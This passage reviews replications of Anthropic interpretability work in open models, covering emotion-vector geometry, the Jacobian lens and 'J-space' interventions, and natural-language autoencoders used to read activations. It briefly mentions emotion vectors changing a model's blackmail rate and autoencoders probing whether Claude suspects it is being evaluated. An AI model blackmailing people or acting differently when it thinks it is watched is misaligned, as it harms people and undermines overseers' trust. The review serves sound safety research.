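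The arousal finding is less certain. In Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the arousal figure reached 0.4 only with stories that Gemma wrote, and stayed at or below 0.21 with Apertus's stories. Hollowell's figure of 0.67 is almost exactly the same as Claude's, but it appeared only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count the finding as replicated.

The depth at which valence appears differs more. In Apertus-8B, the correlation is near zero in the first half of the model and then rises sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaks at layer 16 of 42 and, with Apertus's stories, falls almost to zero by layer 18. Measuring only at the two-thirds depth used for Claude would have missed most of the signal. Gemma's later layers probably still encode valence, since the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors stays similar across layers. Valence may just no longer be the largest axis.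 A valence probe at each layer could test this.

### Why the shared geometry is weak evidence

Hollowell also found much of the geometry in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up before its first layer runs. The embeddings' correlation with valence was already 0.48. Words for similar feelings occur in similar texts, and even simple word vectors that predate large language models capture valence. Any model trained on human writing would probably show some of this pattern, whether or not its emotion vectors affect what it does. The correlation with arousal, by contrast, rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31, so the layers must produce most of it.

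Neither study tested the causal claim that matters for safety, that emotion vectors influence a model's behavior. Van der Ben and colleagues name steering as the next step. Hollowell did not test steering, and a base model has no trained assistant whose preferences could change. Hollowell does cite earlier work that controlled the output of other models with emotion directions, so some causal effect is likely to be general. But that doesn't show that a "desperate" vector makes an open model blackmail someone. A test of that would need many unrelated vectors as controls, because in GLM-5 a vector about bookshelves also changed the blackmail rate.

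### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix directly to an intermediate activation. This works poorly in early and middle layers, which may store a concept along a different direction from the one the matrix reads. Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

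1. Take the residual stream $h_{l,t}$ at layer $l$ and position $t$, and calculate how a tiny change to it would alter the last layer's residual stream at position $t$ and every later position. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian.
2. Average the matrices over positions and 1,000 ordinary texts. This keeps the effects that are common across contexts and averages out those specific to one text.
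3. Multiply any activation from that layer by the averaged matrix, then apply the model's usual final normalisation and output matrix. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

In symbols,

$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t},\qquad \text{lens}(h)=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_lh)\bigr)$$

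where $W_U$ is the output matrix. Suppose that a middle layer stores "spider" as (0, 3), while the output matrix reads "spider" from the first number. The logit lens gives a score of 0. If $J_l$ moves the second number into first place at 0.8 of its size, the J-lens gives 2.4 before normalisation.

Each token also has its own direction at each layer, given by the matching row of $W_UJ_l$, and researchers can use these directions to intervene on the model. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model answered 6 instead of 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Anthropic uses the name "J-space" for the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, and argues that it works as a shared workspace where many parts of the model read and write intermediate results.

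Anthropic also claims that this workspace is selective. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude processed a Spanish passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

### Nanda's repetition on Qwen3.6 27B

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers repeated several of the experiments. Nanda describes the results in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The three researchers computed the lens for Qwen3.6 27B from 25 texts of 128 tokens. Anthropic found in its own checks that 10 texts work almost as well as 1,000.

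| Test | Result in Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept changes what the model reports | weak but positive |
| The model holds a concept in mind on request | moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages; typos | repeated |
| Swapping the middle step of a two-step fact | works, but swapping the answer works better |
| Planning a rhyme; steps of arithmetic | failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate. The table supports this for reading concepts with the lens, but much less for the claim that the model reasons with those concepts. The tests that failed or gave an ambiguous result in Qwen were the causal tests of multi-step reasoning, which he found most convincing in Claude.

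Two-step facts show the difficulty. The question "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" has France as its middle step and Paris as its answer. If the directions for France and Paris overlap, swapping France for another country also partly swaps the answer, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model used a middle step. Anthropic could argue against this explanation in Claude because swapping the middle step worked better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better. Nanda suggests that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy, and that the poetry and arithmetic failures may come from Qwen being a weaker model or from mistakes in the replication.

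The tokeniser also matters, since the lens can only find concepts that are single tokens. Qwen has Chinese tokens for whole phrases, and some that mean "what does this mean" appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise puns, although removing them had little effect. Nanda suspects that English-language models have the same concept but no single token for it. The lens may therefore miss a concept that a model does have because the model's vocabulary has no token for it.

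Nanda's team also tried the lens on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has all five of the frontier features compared here. Computing the lens from four texts took about an hour on eight H200 processors. It "seemed to do reasonably" on their tests, but they didn't check the results closely. Repeating this run carefully would be more useful than testing another small model, because it could test the causal claims in a model much closer to Claude.

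### Smaller Qwen and Gemma models

*JLence*, a code repository, repeats the experiments on a laptop with Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B) and Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), following a blog post's account of Anthropic's paper. It reports that five of six findings reproduce. That count is generous, because the first "finding" is that the code computes the lens correctly, and the fifth, which *JLence* itself calls anecdotal, is based on four questions about the model's desires.

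The clearest success comes from a single prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In all four models, the J-lens ranked "Paris" highly much earlier than the logit lens did. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, shows something similar for one prompt in Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" ranked first in the J-lens at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. Neither example shows that the model used the concept.

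*JLence* also tested an intervention that swapped France for China, which changed a model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together, as in Claude. But the 9B Gemma model failed a control, naming Beijing as Germany's capital with a probability of 0.72 after the same swap. The 1.5B Qwen model also failed the control, and only the 7B Qwen model passed. So in two of the three models, the swap seems to have replaced European countries in general with China.

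The sixth finding, selectivity, failed at every size tested. Swapping Spanish for French changed the language the model named, but also made it continue the passage in French. In another test, *JLence* removed 40 J-space directions from the 9B Gemma model and compared the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size:

| Removed | Multi-step reasoning | Automatic abilities |
|---|---|---|
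| J-space directions | −35.6% | −17.4% |
| Random directions | −31.8% | −42.9% |

*JLence* counts this as a failure because removing the J-space directions damaged reasoning about as much as removing a random subspace did. But removing the J-space directions did less than half as much damage to automatic abilities, which is roughly what Anthropic's claim of selectivity predicts. That difference could be due to chance, because the comparison used only one random subspace, and the language test is a clearer failure.

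*JLence* suggests that selectivity appears only in much larger models. But it also used a simpler method than Anthropic's to choose which directions to remove, so either model size or method could explain the different result. Anthropic has since released its code, and running it on these four models would help separate the two explanations.

A failed swap on one prompt would also be weak evidence against the original finding. *J-Space* reports that in Claude, swaps of this kind gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. A replication needs enough trials to detect an effect that appears only about half the time in the original model.

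### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy takes a single activation and writes a description of it, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is accurate, but training doesn't directly reward it for writing true descriptions.

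The autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, the variance explained rose from 38% to 71% during reinforcement learning. By this measure, the method works about as well in the open model, but the measure doesn't test whether the descriptions are right. In Claude, the share of the descriptions' claims about the text that were false stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved.

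Anthropic used Claude models to test what the descriptions reveal, such as whether Claude suspects that it is being evaluated. These tests don't establish that the versions released for open models are equally informative. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists releases for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, which are all dense models.

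Later work on these autoencoders gives reasons for caution. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Anurin that they mostly summarise the input text, often with invented quotations. One model's descriptions also remained useful for reconstructing another model's activations, though the swap lost the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the content of the descriptions is therefore information that any model reading the same text would have. This may come from the training recipe, which starts by teaching the first copy to imitate Claude's summaries of the text.

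Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic say that an autoencoder seems to keep working on fine-tuned versions of its model, but that they hadn't studied this closely. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this more carefully on 12 open models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The unchanged autoencoders named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. This is good evidence that autoencoders carry over to lightly fine-tuned copies of their models, although an autoencoder could partly guess the word from the hints where they appear in the text.

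### Selection and the strength of a repetition

Researchers are less likely to publish failed replications, especially when they suspect their own code. If half of all attempts succeed, and researchers publish every success but only one failure in five, 83% of published replications will be successes. *JLence* and Nanda's commentary are useful partly because they report their failures. Choosing the best layer or the most striking prompt similarly inflates the apparent success rate within a single study.

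Selection matters more for a result that would often appear anyway. Suppose a valence axis shows up in 90% of models that use emotion vectors as Claude does, and in 60% of models that don't. Finding one multiplies the odds that the model works like Claude by only 1.5, which raises a probability of 50% to 60%. If a steering effect shows up in 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, finding it multiplies the odds by 12, which raises the same 50% to 92%. These percentages are invented, but the valence already present in Gemma's token embeddings is a good reason to think the geometry alone is common.

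Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the layer, prompts and success criterion before they run the experiment, and by publishing the result either way. Hollowell did part of this by copying Anthropic's settings without tuning them on Gemma, but set no numerical threshold for success in advance. For emotion vectors, the most useful next replication would be to steer an instruction-tuned open model at a layer chosen beforehand.
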